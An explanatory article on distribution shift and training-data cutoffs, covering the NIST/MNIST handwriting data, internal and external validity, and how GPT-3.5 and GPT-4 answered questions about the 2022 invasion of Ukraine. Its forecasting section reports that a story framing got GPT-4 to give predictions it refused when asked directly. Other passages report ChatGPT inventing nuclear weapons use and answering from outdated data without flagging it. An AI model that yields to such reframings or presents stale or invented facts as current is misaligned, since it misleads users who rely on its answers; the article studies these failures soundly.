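# External validity of trained models when the world changes: training-data cutoffs and tests for distribution shift

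## What does it mean for a trained model to have external validity?

External validity is the extent to which a result found on one set of data, in one setting and period, holds for other data, settings and periods. For a trained model, which is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules, the result is usually a score, such as the share of digits it reads or questions it answers correctly. The model's makers collect examples up to some date, fit the model to them, measure how well it does, and then use it on cases that did not exist when they measured it.

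### Training, parameters and the held-out test

A program that reads handwritten digits is a simple example of a trained model. In *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, LeCun, Jackel and colleagues compared several such programs at AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1995. The simplest takes an image of 20 by 20 pixels, or 400 numbers. For each of the ten digits, it multiplies every pixel by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant. Its answer is the digit with the largest total. It has 4,010 parameters, or adjustable numbers: 4,000 weights and ten constants.

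Training adjusts a model's parameters to bring its answers closer to the right ones. The loss measures how wrong the answers are. In the simplest version, it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the error rate. A language model trains on stretches of text, and its loss is high wherever it gave a low probability to the word that came next. Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed even when the world changes, unless someone trains the model again.

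A large enough model can more or less memorize its training examples, so a low loss on them is weak evidence that it will do well on new ones. Developers therefore hold back part of the data as a test set, train on the rest, and compute the loss on the test set. The 4,010-parameter digit reader got 8.4% of its test digits wrong, while the best entry in the comparison, a committee of three neural networks, got 0.7% wrong.

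### What the test score estimates

Write x for an input, y for the right answer to it, f for the trained model and ℓ for the loss. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of meeting each pair of input and right answer. The expected loss is the average loss over all possible pairs, each weighted by its probability:

$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\,\ell(f(x),y)$$

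Nobody can compute this sum, because nobody has the full list of pairs. What the makers have is n test cases and the average loss on them:

$$\hat R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

If every test case is drawn from P and none was used to build f, each term of the second sum has expectation R_P(f), and so does their average. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning it is right on average across test sets, though it may be too high or too low on any one of them. If the draws are also independent, the estimate gets more precise as n grows. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, give the usual 95% interval for an error rate ν as roughly ν ± 2√(ν(1−ν)/n). For an error rate of 1% on 10,000 test cases, the interval is 1% ± 0.2%.

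Cases are "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d., if they are drawn independently from a single distribution. Exchangeability is a weaker condition that requires only that every ordering of the cases be equally probable. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) gives exchangeability as the reason machine learning students are taught to split their data at random. Shuffling a dataset and cutting it in two makes the halves exchangeable by construction, even if the data took twenty years to collect and changed a great deal in that time. Shuffling does not make next year's cases exchangeable with the collected ones, because next year's cases were not in the dataset.

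Let Q be the distribution of those later cases. Anyone who uses the old score as a forecast is then off by

$$R_Q(f)-R_P(f)=\sum_{x,y}\big[Q(x,y)-P(x,y)\big]\,\ell(f(x),y)$$

This gap is zero if Q equals P. It can also be zero by luck, if the model does equally well on the cases that have become more common and those that have become rarer. The gap does not depend on the size of the test set. A hundred times as many test cases would narrow the interval around R_P(f) tenfold but leave the gap unchanged.

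### The NIST digits

An early competition shows how large the gap can be. In 1992 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Census Bureau, which hoped to save labour in processing handwritten forms, tested how well machines could read hand-printed characters. By NIST's account, 29 groups from North America and Europe responded. Each received training images and, later, a second set to classify, and all but three submitted results.

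The training digits came from Census Bureau field staff, and the test digits came from 500 high school students in Maryland. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025) reports that NIST picked the students to supply a hard test from a new population. LeCun and colleagues recall that many competitors were distressed because they had error rates below 1% on validation sets held back from the training data but did much worse on the official test. NIST disclosed only after the competition that the two sets represented different distributions.

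Grother (1993), in *Cross Validation Comparison of NIST OCR Databases*, then measured the difference directly. He took 500 writers from each population, trained a simple classifier on the digits of 450 writers in one population, and tested it on groups of 50 writers from either the same population or the other.

| Training digits | Error on Census staff | Error on students |
|---|---|---|
| Census staff | 1.7% | 6.8% |
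| Students | 3.5% | 3.8% |

The top row reproduces the competitors' experience on a small scale, with the error rate quadrupling when the writers change. The difference is 28.5 times its standard error, so chance cannot explain it. Grother describes the Census staff as motivated permanent employees and the students as more diverse and varied in their motivation. The students also wrote the European seven, which has a bar through its stem, far more often. In the formula above, a crossed seven is a pair (x, y) with a small P, a larger Q and, for a model that has seen few of them, a high loss.

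The bottom row, which is less well known, shows that a classifier trained on the students' digits does about equally well on both populations. Grother infers that the students' digits include the range of shapes found among the staff, along with others. But on Census digits the student-trained classifier makes twice as many errors as the Census-trained one, so the better training set depends on whose handwriting the machine will read.

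LeCun and colleagues responded by remixing the data. They split the students' digits by writer, putting the first 250 students in a new training set and the other 250 in a new test set. They then added Census digits to bring each set to 60,000 images, though they used only 10,000 of the test images. The result is MNIST ("modified NIST"), which has been a standard test collection in machine learning for decades. *The MNIST Database*, the collection's own page, states that no writer appears in both sets. This helps keep the test independent, because two sevens written by the same person are hardly separate evidence.

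They had sound reasons for remixing the data. Their methods adjusted a model's capacity, roughly its number of free parameters, to the quantity and complexity of the training data, and that tuning breaks down when the test data follow another distribution. They also acknowledged that such a mismatch can certainly occur in a real application. But the remix changed what the test measures. The original test measured how well a model trained on one group of people reads the handwriting of another. In the MNIST test, the new writers come from the same two groups the model trained on, in equal parts.

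Even that score is an average over two unlike halves. Yadav and Bottou traced each MNIST digit back to its writer and found that the Census half of the 10,000 test images, the work of only 48 people, is so clean that it adds little to the total error. A network with an error rate of 0.82% on the whole set could therefore be close to 1.6% on the students. (Anyone who wants to separate the halves should know that the MNIST page has them the wrong way round: by Yadav and Bottou's tracing, the students come first.)

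They also reconstructed the 50,000 test digits that LeCun and colleagues had left out, which had been unavailable for 25 years. The same network misclassified 1.08% of these, compared with 0.82% of the published ones. Both sets come from the same two populations, but the Census digits among the 50,000 were mostly written by employees other than those 48, which may explain part of the difference. An unbiased estimate also requires that nobody used the test cases in building f, but for 25 years researchers had kept the designs that scored well on the same 10,000 images, which may have contributed too. The difference was small, and the ranking of different methods stayed mostly the same.

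### Internal and external validity

Social scientists had named these two problems long before. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) recount in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity* that the psychologist Donald Campbell drew the distinction in 1957 for experiments on people. Internal validity was the question of whether the treatment really made a difference "in this specific instance", and external validity was the question "to what populations, settings, and variables can this effect be generalized?"

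*Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (2002) discusses a job-training trial that had internal validity but limited external validity. Researchers randomly assigned adults with intellectual disabilities to either the usual services or training with a paid job. The training raised employment and earnings, and the researchers could attribute these gains to it because assignment was random. But only 5% of the people they invited had volunteered, and the researchers had screened out two thirds of those volunteers. None of the 12 sites was in the South, and participants with an IQ below 40 gained little or nothing. The finding was true of the people in the trial, but they represented only a small part of the population a national programme would serve.

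The terms have to be stretched somewhat to apply to trained models, because Campbell was asking about causes and a test score is not the effect of a treatment. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, keep his causal sense. Their treatments are changes to how developers train a model, and external validity concerns whether an effect measured on a small, cheap model also holds for a large one. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023), in *Making Intelligence*, depart further from Campbell's meaning. They liken internal validity to accuracy under cross-validation, which repeatedly splits one body of data into training and test parts.

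The looser usage suits a deployed model. A test score is internally valid if it is correct for the data behind it, which requires correct labels, enough cases, and no cases that were used in training. It is externally valid if it also holds for cases collected elsewhere or later. Grother's 1.7% error rate was correct for Census staff, but a school that had bought the classifier because of that figure would have had four times as many errors.

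Shadish and colleagues argue that validity belongs to inferences and not to methods, so a sentence such as "this model is valid" is at best shorthand. The same model, with the same score, can support one conclusion and fail to support another. They also side with the psychologist Lee Cronbach, who held that most questions of external validity are about people and settings outside the study, because the questions only come up once it is over. Some scientists replied that science should not address such questions until somebody runs a new study. Shadish and colleagues answer that both science and policy need such extrapolations, and that most of them change only a few features of the original study at once. Everyone who uses a trained model has to extrapolate, since the cases they bring to it come after the test.

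### What a claim of validity has to name

If validity belongs to inferences, the inference has to be stated explicitly. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that each study state the population, task, organisational context and AI system for which its findings should hold. Neither this list nor the 2002 definition of external validity includes time, although Cook and Campbell's 1979 definition included persons, settings and times. For a model with fixed parameters in a changing world, the inference needs to specify the period as well as the task, the population of cases and the setting.

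The task a model is tested on tends to be narrower than its name suggests. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) define a task as a particular specification of a problem, as represented in a dataset, and object to treating scores on such datasets as measures of general "language understanding" or "visual understanding". That is a fault of construct validity, the match between a measure and what it is supposed to measure. The fault is present from the day a test is released, whether or not the world changes afterwards.

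Setting matters because a model usually does one step of a longer job. The competition covered isolated characters, already cut out of the page. In *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference*, Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues (1992) warned buyers that the results allowed no valid comparison of systems for processing entire forms. Their only recommendation was to test any system thoroughly on data from the buyer's own application, in a realistic setting. A complete claim for Grother's Census-trained classifier would be roughly that it misreads 1.7% of single digits (task) written by Census field staff (population), already separated from one another (setting), in samples from around 1990 (period).

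### Distribution shift and knowledge cutoff

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution behind a model's training and test data and the distribution of the cases it meets in use. In the notation above, Q differs from P. The inputs, the frequency of the outcomes, or the right answer to the same input may change, and these changes do different kinds of harm. Distribution shift can occur even when nothing in the world has changed. Thomas and colleagues examined three large collections of web text that developers use to train language models, and found the sharpest yearly change in the mix of subjects in 2017. That year Common Crawl, the web archive behind all three, widened its coverage, and the number of distinct websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two.

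A knowledge cutoff is the date at which a developer says a model's training data end, though the model's knowledge of a given subject may stop earlier or later. Passing that date does not by itself cause a shift, since seven times eight has the same answer however old the model's data are. A shift can also happen without any years passing, as it did when Census-trained readers misread the students' sevens. But no training example can reflect what happened after the cutoff. Thomas and colleagues point out that much of a language model's training text is years old before training begins, while the text it processes in use often dates from after the cutoff. A random split of the old text cannot represent that situation, but a time split, in which every test item is later than every training item, comes closer.

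Suppose a language model's training data end in September 2021, and its developer finds that it correctly answers 80% of questions about Eastern European politics in a randomly held-out portion of those data. That figure may be sound, but it covers only questions about events up to September 2021. On 24 February 2022, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Within a day, people were asking different questions about the region, and the correct answers to some earlier questions had changed.

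## What could a model whose data stopped in September 2021 say about the 2022 invasion of Ukraine?

Several models with roughly this cutoff were in public use by the spring of 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March and offered it through its chat service, ChatGPT, which until then had run on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT sometimes gave the exact date of the invasion, and at other times answered as if Russia had last attacked Ukraine in 2014. So it was too simple to say, as people commonly did, that these models had no information about the war because their data stopped five months before it began.

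### The cutoff and its footnote

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 "generally lacks knowledge" of events after September 2021, when "the vast majority" of its pre-training data ends. A little newer material went into both pre-training and post-training, according to a footnote. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. In post-training, developers use people's ratings of its answers, among other things, to teach it to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Because post-training happens later, the people who write and rate the examples may mention recent events. OpenAI did not disclose how much newer material there was or what it covered.

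Some of ChatGPT's training data evidently concerned the war. On 9 April 2023, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues asked it about the recent Russian invasion of Ukraine (*FRESHLLMS*, 2023). It replied that Russia had begun a military invasion in late February 2022, and described sanctions and failed attempts at a ceasefire. When they asked when Russia had invaded, it answered 24 February 2022.

Parts of this exchange are weak evidence. The request already mentioned an invasion, and remarks about heavy casualties and sanctions would fit many wars. ChatGPT also had access to the current date, which may be why its reply described the situation "as of April 2023". The day of the invasion is stronger evidence because it is very hard to guess, neither question gave it away, and no text from September 2021 could have contained it. Vu and colleagues concluded that both ChatGPT and GPT-4 had been exposed to data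 from after their cutoff.

A few weeks earlier, after several Ukrainian news outlets reported that ChatGPT did not know about the full-scale war, Ukraine's Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law (2023) ran a similar check, described in *ChatGPT is a Russian propaganda "consumer"*. It asked ChatGPT what happened in Ukraine on 24 February 2022, so this time the question gave the date but not the event. ChatGPT correctly described troops entering from Donbas, Crimea and the Chernihiv and Sumy regions, and Ukraine declaring martial law, but it also falsely reported several cases of nuclear weapons use. A small amount of text from after September 2021 could produce this mixture, if it was enough to give the model an outline of the war but too little to rule out false details.

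Vu and colleagues' wider results suggest that the later material was thin. On 26 April 2023 they tested models, without access to a search engine, on human-written questions about current and past facts. Judged on main answers alone, GPT-4 was right on 80.9% of questions about knowledge from before 2022 and 14.9% of those about later knowledge, while ChatGPT was right on 76.6% and 12.8%. A model could answer even some of the later questions correctly without later data. For example, *Succession* had won the most recent Emmy for best drama, but it had also won in 2020, so a model could be right by repeating an old answer.

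A stated cutoff therefore describes most of a model's training data, but not necessarily all of it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that developers state the date to tell users when answers may become unreliable, and do not guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. Some developers now give two dates. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose pre-training data run to September 2025 and whose post-training data run to May 2026. Someone who relied only on the earlier date would overlook the eight months between them.

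### Four kinds of request

Whether a model "knows about" the invasion depends partly on what the user asks it to do. The user may ask it to report the event, answer a question whose answer the event changed, or do a task that assumes the event happened. The user may also describe the event in the prompt, the text given to the model, and ask it to reason from that description.

Without text from after the invasion began, a model could offer at most background and a probability, not a report of the event. In *Forecasting Geopolitical Conflicts Using GPT-3 AI*, Jungwirth and Haluza (2023) asked a version of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, for possible futures of "the Ukrainian conflict" and the probability of each, without using the word "war". By their account, the model's data ended in June 2021. It gave 40% to continued Russian occupation of parts of Ukraine, 30% to a peace agreement, 20%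 to full-scale war and 10% to an international intervention that forced peace. It also described the conflict as more than six years old, which fits the viewpoint of 2020 or 2021.

Jungwirth and Haluza concluded that the model's ability to predict real events was limited. That may be true, but one event is little evidence of whether 20% was a bad estimate, since things with a 20% probability happen one time in five. A clearer flaw is that the list's probabilities add up to 100%, as if only one scenario could come true. Jungwirth and Haluza found that two had, since Russia kept the territory it already held and the conflict became a full-scale war.

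A model is more likely to mislead on questions whose answers have changed, because it can still answer fluently from old text. In *Can ChatGPT Solve Pressing Problems in Global Ethics?*, Jacqueline Dufalla (2023) asked ChatGPT whether it was right for Russia to invade Ukraine. ChatGPT declined to pass moral judgement but wrote that many countries had condemned Russia, over one hundred of them "as of September 2021". Dufalla had to ask further questions before it stated that it had no data on the current conflict. Its first answer had been about Russia's 2014 annexation of Crimea.

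The political scientist Brantly had a similar experience, recorded in the Tech4Humanity Lab's undated transcript *ChatGPT, War, and Diplomacy*. Brantly asked who had started the war, and then who had started the "current" war. Both times, ChatGPT gave the same account of a conflict that began in 2014. This would have been a reasonable answer in September 2021. The word "current" does not specify a date, and nearly everything in the training data about fighting between Russia and Ukraine concerned the earlier war. A few later documents may not outweigh that material, which would explain how the same service could date the invasion for one user and omit it for another. The failure is harder to notice when the question does not mention the war. According to text from 2021, the quickest way from Warsaw to Kyiv is to fly, but Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights on the day of the invasion.

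ChatGPT responded inconsistently to prompts that presupposed the war. When Brantly asked what Russia had done to Ukraine since February 2022, it replied that its knowledge ended in 2021. This failure does little harm because the reply disclosed the gap. When Dufalla asked whether Russia's nuclear threats against Ukraine in 2022 were ethical, ChatGPT accepted the premise, answered that one would have to judge the threats by international law, and discussed how to evaluate them if Russia had legitimate security concerns. That answer could apply to almost any country's threats, and it gave readers no sign that ChatGPT might have no information about these.

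A cutoff should not stop a model from reasoning about an event that the user describes, because the prompt then contains the information the parameters lack. But when Brantly told ChatGPT that Russia had been waging a full-scale war of aggression since February 2022, ChatGPT apologised that its training data only went up to 2021. Brantly had not asked a question, so the reply is weak evidence that the model could not reason about the war. GPT-4 also answered far more of Vu and colleagues' questions correctly when they put search results in its prompt. ChatGPT more likely apologised because post-training had taught it to mention its cutoff whenever a later date came up, even if the user had just supplied the missing information.

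### Refusals and wrong answers

A model's score on recent events depends heavily on how often it declines to answer. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured this in *DECODINGTRUST* with multiple-choice questions about news from sources such as CNN and USA Today. They used 855 questions from 2020, which the models' training data should cover, and 263 from 6 January to 10 March 2023, which they assumed it did not. They gave both sets to the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and recorded how many questions each model answered correctly and how many it refused; the rest were wrong answers.

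| Model and questions | Right | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 2020 | 73.45% | 15.91% | 10.64% |
| GPT-4, 2020 | 77.43% | 14.74% | 7.83% |
| GPT-3.5, 2023 | 44.49% | 35.74% | 19.77% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 20.15% | 72.62% | 7.23% |

GPT-4's accuracy on news questions fell by 57 percentage points between the two sets, while GPT-3.5's fell by 29. GPT-4's drop came from refusals, which accuracy counts as failures, and its share of wrong answers did not rise. Of the 263 questions from 2023, GPT-4 got 53 right, refused 191 and got 19 wrong. GPT-3.5 got 117 right, refused 94 and got 52 wrong.

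GPT-4 misled less often than GPT-3.5 mainly because it answered fewer questions (72 against 169), not because it knew more about 2023. When it did answer, it was right 73.6% of the time, only slightly more often than GPT-3.5 at 69.2%. Which behaviour is better depends on how much harm an error does. If a right answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and a wrong answer loses c points, GPT-3.5 scores 117 − 52c and GPT-4 scores 53 − 19c, so GPT-4 comes out ahead once c is more than about 1.9. GPT-3.5 is therefore the better choice for a pub quiz, but GPT-4 is clearly preferable for deciding whether a road near the front is safe.

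Vu and colleagues found the same contrast with questions that had no answer choices. GPT-4 refused to answer 60% of the questions about fast-changing facts, and ChatGPT refused 16%.

Although GPT-4 refused more often, about one in four of the answers it gave about 2023 were wrong, compared with one in eleven for 2020. Wang and colleagues therefore tried adding "I don't know" to the choices. GPT-4 then declined 89% of the 2023 questions and got only four wrong. But it also declined 37% of the 2020 questions, up from 15%, and its accuracy for that year fell from 77% to 61% because it declined questions it could have answered. GPT-3.5 hardly benefited from the extra choice and still got 17% of the 2023 questions wrong.

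GPT-3.5 answered 117 of its 169 questions from 2023 correctly, whereas random guessing among the four choices would have given it about 42. Wang and colleagues observed that the models could easily infer certain kinds of answer, since some choices are more plausible than others even to someone who hasn't read the news. Later training data may also have helped, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. It also cannot show that the passage of time caused the whole fall in accuracy, because the 2023 questions may have been harder or easier than those from 2020.

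### Forecasting 2022 from 2021

A model that can infer some answers about events it has not seen may be able to forecast. In the spring of 2023, Pham and Cunningham (*ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, 2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about events in 2022. Both models had a stated cutoff of September 2021 at the time. Two research assistants each entered every prompt 50 times, giving 100 answers per prompt. Some prompts asked directly for a prediction, while others asked for a story set in the future in which a character announced the result.

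Pham and Cunningham first checked for knowledge of 2022 by asking for facts that nobody could have predicted: winning lottery numbers, the four semi-finalists and the champion of the American college basketball tournament, and the highest-grossing films of January to April 2022. Both models failed under both kinds of prompt.

They then turned to the Academy Awards of 27 March 2022. The direct prompt listed the nominees and asked which was most likely to win. The story prompt gave the same list and asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony on television and the presenter reads out the winner. These are the shares of GPT-4's answers that named the actual winner:

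| Award (winner) | Direct prompt | Story prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting Actor (Troy Kotsur) | 25% | 100% |
| Actor (Will Smith) | 19% | 97% |
| Supporting Actress (Ariana DeBose) | 35% | 99% |
| Actress (Jessica Chastain) | 13% | 42% |
| Picture (*CODA*) | 2% | 18% |

The direct prompts did badly partly because GPT-4 often refused to choose or named several people. It did this much less often with the story prompt. Pham and Cunningham suspect that OpenAI had discouraged its models from making predictions, and that fiction got around the restriction. GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4 with stories. It chose Smith 80% of the time and DeBose 73%, but named J. K. Simmons as Supporting Actor in 83% of its answers and Kotsur in only 2%.

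Repeating the same answer a hundred times amounts to making one forecast, as when GPT-3.5 steadily preferred Simmons. GPT-4 effectively made five forecasts, and its most frequent answer was right in all four acting categories. Each category had five nominees, so random guessing would get all four right about once in 625 attempts. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, and GPT-4 probably either predicted the winners or already had some knowledge of the results.

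Both models refused to forecast inflation when asked directly, so Pham and Cunningham asked for a scene in which an economist tells a class the monthly American inflation and unemployment rates from September 2021 onwards. Few of the results were close. The spread of GPT-4's answers included the actual inflation rate in only four months. They got better results by asking for a speech by Jerome Powell, the chair of the US central bank, set in October 2022. In every month, GPT-4's answers spanned the inflation rate that consumers expected in a University of Michigan survey. But the actual rate was an outlier in eight of the months, and the answers varied widely. For October 2021, one month past the cutoff, the middle 90% of them ran from 2.5% to 6.25%.

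These inflation forecasts look like real forecasts, though not very good ones. A model trained on the inflation reports of 2022 would presumably have repeated the published figures. The unemployment forecasts in GPT-4's Powell speech were better. They followed the decline over the year, and their range included the true rate every month.

Pham and Cunningham then added two sentences to the Powell prompt, telling the models that Russia had invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and that the United States and Europe were leading an embargo on Russian oil and gas. An embargo on a major energy exporter should raise inflation forecasts, but GPT-4's median forecasts fell, to below both the actual rate and consumers' expectations. Its unemployment forecasts also got worse. GPT-3.5 did raise its median inflation forecast sharply for March 2022, but its forecasts for earlier months were lower than they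 had been without the news, even though a war that began in late February could not have reduced inflation the previous autumn. The added information changed the models' forecasts, but much of the change had nothing to do with economics.

### Was it foresight?

Pham and Cunningham regard all of these answers as genuine predictions. Besides the checks on unpredictable facts, they point out that neither assistant had switched on ChatGPT's new web search. For a revised version of the paper, *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?* (2024), they repeated the experiments in May 2024, when the models' training data included 2022. GPT-4 was now right 100% of the time in many cases. They infer from its poorer results in 2023 that it had been forecasting from older data alone.

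The inference is too strong because the second round shows only that the 2023 models did not have full coverage of 2022. OpenAI's footnote describes a small amount of later data, and a model with patchy knowledge of 2022 would also do worse than one with full coverage. Either foresight or a partial leak could therefore explain Pham and Cunningham's results.

Other evidence makes a leak a serious possibility. The assistants collected the Oscar answers between 1 April and 4 May 2023, and it was on 9 April that ChatGPT gave Vu and colleagues the date of the invasion. That version of the service had picked up at least one fact from 2022. Leaked knowledge is also likely to be uneven, because a famous event leaves far more text behind than a lottery draw. The 2022 ceremony was unusually famous, since Will Smith walked on stage and slapped the presenter Chris Rock shortly before winning his award.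 DeBose's result is hard to explain by foresight. She won for *West Side Story*, which did not open until December 2021, so no reviews of her performance existed at the cutoff. (Rita Moreno had won an Oscar for the same role in 1962, which might have tipped a guess her way.)

Some of the results are evidence against this. The models did not identify the winner of the college basketball final, a well-known event. If GPT-4's training data had included even a short report of the Oscars, it should have named *CODA* as the Best Picture winner, but it did so only 18% of the time.

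Leakage also varies between versions of a model. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) tested the GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 versions that OpenAI released in November 2023 on 20 major events from June to September 2023, after both models' cutoffs. Neither model showed knowledge of any of these events, while GPT-4 answered all 20 questions about events shortly before its own cutoff of April 2023. This is good evidence that a later version need not leak much, though a model that could answer questions about up to about 14% of such events could plausibly fail all 20. The test does not show whether the versions that Pham and Cunningham used in the spring leaked.

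The inflation figures are therefore the most likely to be real forecasts from 2021 data, and they were mediocre. The Oscar predictions were much more impressive, but we can't tell how much of their accuracy came from foresight. The same uncertainty affects newer models. *WorldReasoner* (2026) found that a forecasting test can substantially overstate a model's ability if it includes questions about events that were already under way before the model's cutoff.

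## Why does a trained model fail when the world changes?

The invasion of Ukraine changed both the questions people asked about the region and some of the right answers, and either change can lower a model's accuracy. A developer can see the change in questions by reading them, but reading them won't show that the right answers have changed.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

There are two ways to split the joint distribution of inputs x and right answers y:

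$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

In the first factorization, P(x)P(y|x), P(x) is the frequency of each input and P(y|x) is the probability of each outcome given that input. In the second, P(y)P(x|y), P(y) is the frequency of each outcome and P(x|y) is the probability of each input among cases with that outcome. Each kind of shift changes one of these factors. The medical examples below come from *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025).

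| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(x)$ | $P(y\mid x)$ | The mix of patients changes |
| Label shift | $P(y)$ | $P(x\mid y)$ | Flu becomes more common in its season |
| Concept shift | $P(y\mid x)$ | $P(x)$, in the strictest definition | New medical guidelines come in |

Whether to expect covariate or label shift depends on whether the inputs cause the label or the reverse. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) links covariate shift to predicting effects from causes, and label shift to predicting causes from effects. Diagnosis predicts causes from effects because diseases cause symptoms, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out. More people have flu in January than in July, but flu causes much the same symptoms in both months.

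The categories overlap, though. Suppose that 80% of flu patients have both a fever and a cough, and so do 10% of other patients. If 2% of all patients have flu, a patient with both symptoms has a 14% chance of having it. If 20% have flu, the chance is 67%. A model that answers "not flu" for these symptoms would go from usually right to usually wrong, although only P(y), the share of patients with flu, has changed. This may be why Dolin and colleagues also list changes in how common an outcome is among the causes of concept shift. The overlap disappears if the input determines the answer, as a perfectly reliable laboratory test would. *Dive into Deep Learning* notes that covariate shift and label shift can both hold in that case.

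### A worked example

Suppose that 90% of the questions a language model receives are about established facts, which it answers with 95% accuracy, and 10% are about an unfolding conflict, which it answers with 40% accuracy. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.9\times 95\%+0.1\times 40\%=89.5\%$$

If a war shifts the mix of questions from 90/10 to 60/40, overall accuracy falls to 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 40% = 73%, even though the model is as good at each kind of question as before. If the mix stays at 90/10 but events make a third of the model's correct answers in the first group wrong, accuracy in that group drops from 95% to 63.3%, and overall accuracy drops to 61%. If both changes happen, overall accuracy is 54%.

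Someone who saw only the questions could detect the change in the mix by counting or with a formal test, since questions about the conflict go from one in ten to four in ten. They could not detect that some of the correct answers had changed, because users ask the same questions as before. The model's output would not reveal it either, because a model with fixed parameters gives the same answers with the same confidence. Tasche (2023) states the general point that, without labels, nobody can distinguish two joint distributions that have the same distribution of inputs. Somebody has to look up the new answers to find which old ones are now wrong. Dolin and colleagues report that in medicine such fresh labels are often late, expensive or unavailable.

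With both changes, accuracy falls by 35.5 percentage points, and it is natural to ask how much of that each change caused. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, use a standard decomposition. Write L_P(x) for the model's average loss on input x under the old truth and L_Q(x) for its average loss under the new one:

$$R_Q(f)-R_P(f)=\underbrace{\sum_x\big[Q(x)-P(x)\big]L_P(x)}_{\text{covariate shift}}+\underbrace{\sum_x Q(x)\big[L_Q(x)-L_P(x)\big]}_{\text{concept shift}}$$

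This calculation changes the mix of questions first (89.5 to 73, a loss of 16.5 points) and the correct answers second (73 to 54, a loss of 19). It would be equally valid to change the answers first, and then they account for 28.5 points and the mix for only 7. The order matters because the war drew users away from the group of questions whose answers it had changed.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid the dependence on order by measuring the change in truth on a compromise mix, which gives most weight to inputs that are common both before and after. Their formula gives a compromise of about 82/18 here. Moving from the old mix to the compromise accounts for 4.5 points of the loss, the change in truth for 25.9, and moving from the compromise to the new mix for 5.1. They acknowledge that other compromises would also work, so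 the exact split of the loss is still partly a convention.

The right fix depends on which kind of change caused the failure. One model, trained on data from West Virginia, used demographics to predict whether people had jobs. It was 70% accurate there but 61% accurate in Maryland. If Maryland has more of the people who were hard to predict in West Virginia, giving such people more weight in training may be enough. If people with the same demographics are more or less likely to have a job in Maryland than in West Virginia, the developer needs new data from Maryland or further facts about each person.

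### Inputs unlike anything in training

The worked example assumed that every question was of a kind found in the training data. But a war also brings new names, weapons and agreements, so some inputs have P(x) = 0 and Q(x) > 0. The training data contain no such cases, so the old P(y|x) is undefined for them. Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that this breaks the usual measure of concept shift. That measure averages the difference between the old and new right answers over the new inputs, and if some of those inputs have no old answer, the average can take any value.

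One proposed method pairs new inputs with nearby old ones and compares the answers within each pair. The bound on the resulting error assumes that the model's output changes gradually with its input. That assumption seems reasonable for many physical measurements but suits questions less well, because changing one name or year can change the right answer completely.

A model produces an output even when the input is unfamiliar. A simple model trained to read digits, for example, would still report a digit if given a picture of a letter. Language models have a subtler problem, because new things often get old names. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Iota, a 2020 hurricane. A model trained on older data would associate the word mainly with the Greek letter. Asked which countries the 2020 hurricane season affected,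 it might not identify a passage about the damage Iota did in Nicaragua as relevant, even with the passage in its input.

### Clues that worked only under the old conditions

Some inputs stay familiar and still stop predicting the answer. Usually the relationship depended all along on some circumstance c that nobody recorded:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_c P(c\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,c)$$

For example, the quickest way to get from Warsaw to Kyiv depends on one circumstance, whether Ukraine's airspace is open. It was open throughout nearly all the text used to train a model from 2021, so the training data gave little sign that the answer "fly" depended on it. The rule "fly if the airspace is open" held both before and after the invasion. Only the circumstance changed, but for a model given only x, this looks like a change in P(y|x). Cai and colleagues list shifts in unrecorded factors among the causes of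 concept shift, along with changes in measurement error and in users' behaviour.

The blog essay *External Validity* gives an example from education. In 2020, writing assistants offered little more than grammar and style suggestions. After ChatGPT launched, students could hand over most of the writing. A model trained on 2020 data to predict how writing assistants affect students' performance would be based on a different kind of tool from the ones students can use now.

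According to the same essay, new training data help only if the inputs still contain enough information about the answer. A sharper camera changes which pixels indicate a hot dog, but the hot dog is still in the picture, so retraining works. If the old clue no longer carries the information, a retrained model will mostly learn to ignore it, and someone has to find a better clue. The essay also cites the well-known failures of Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from web searches, and of Zillow's $6 billion venture in buying and reselling homes. It does not establish what caused either one, so they are weak evidence for this mechanism in particular.

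### When a model changes its own data

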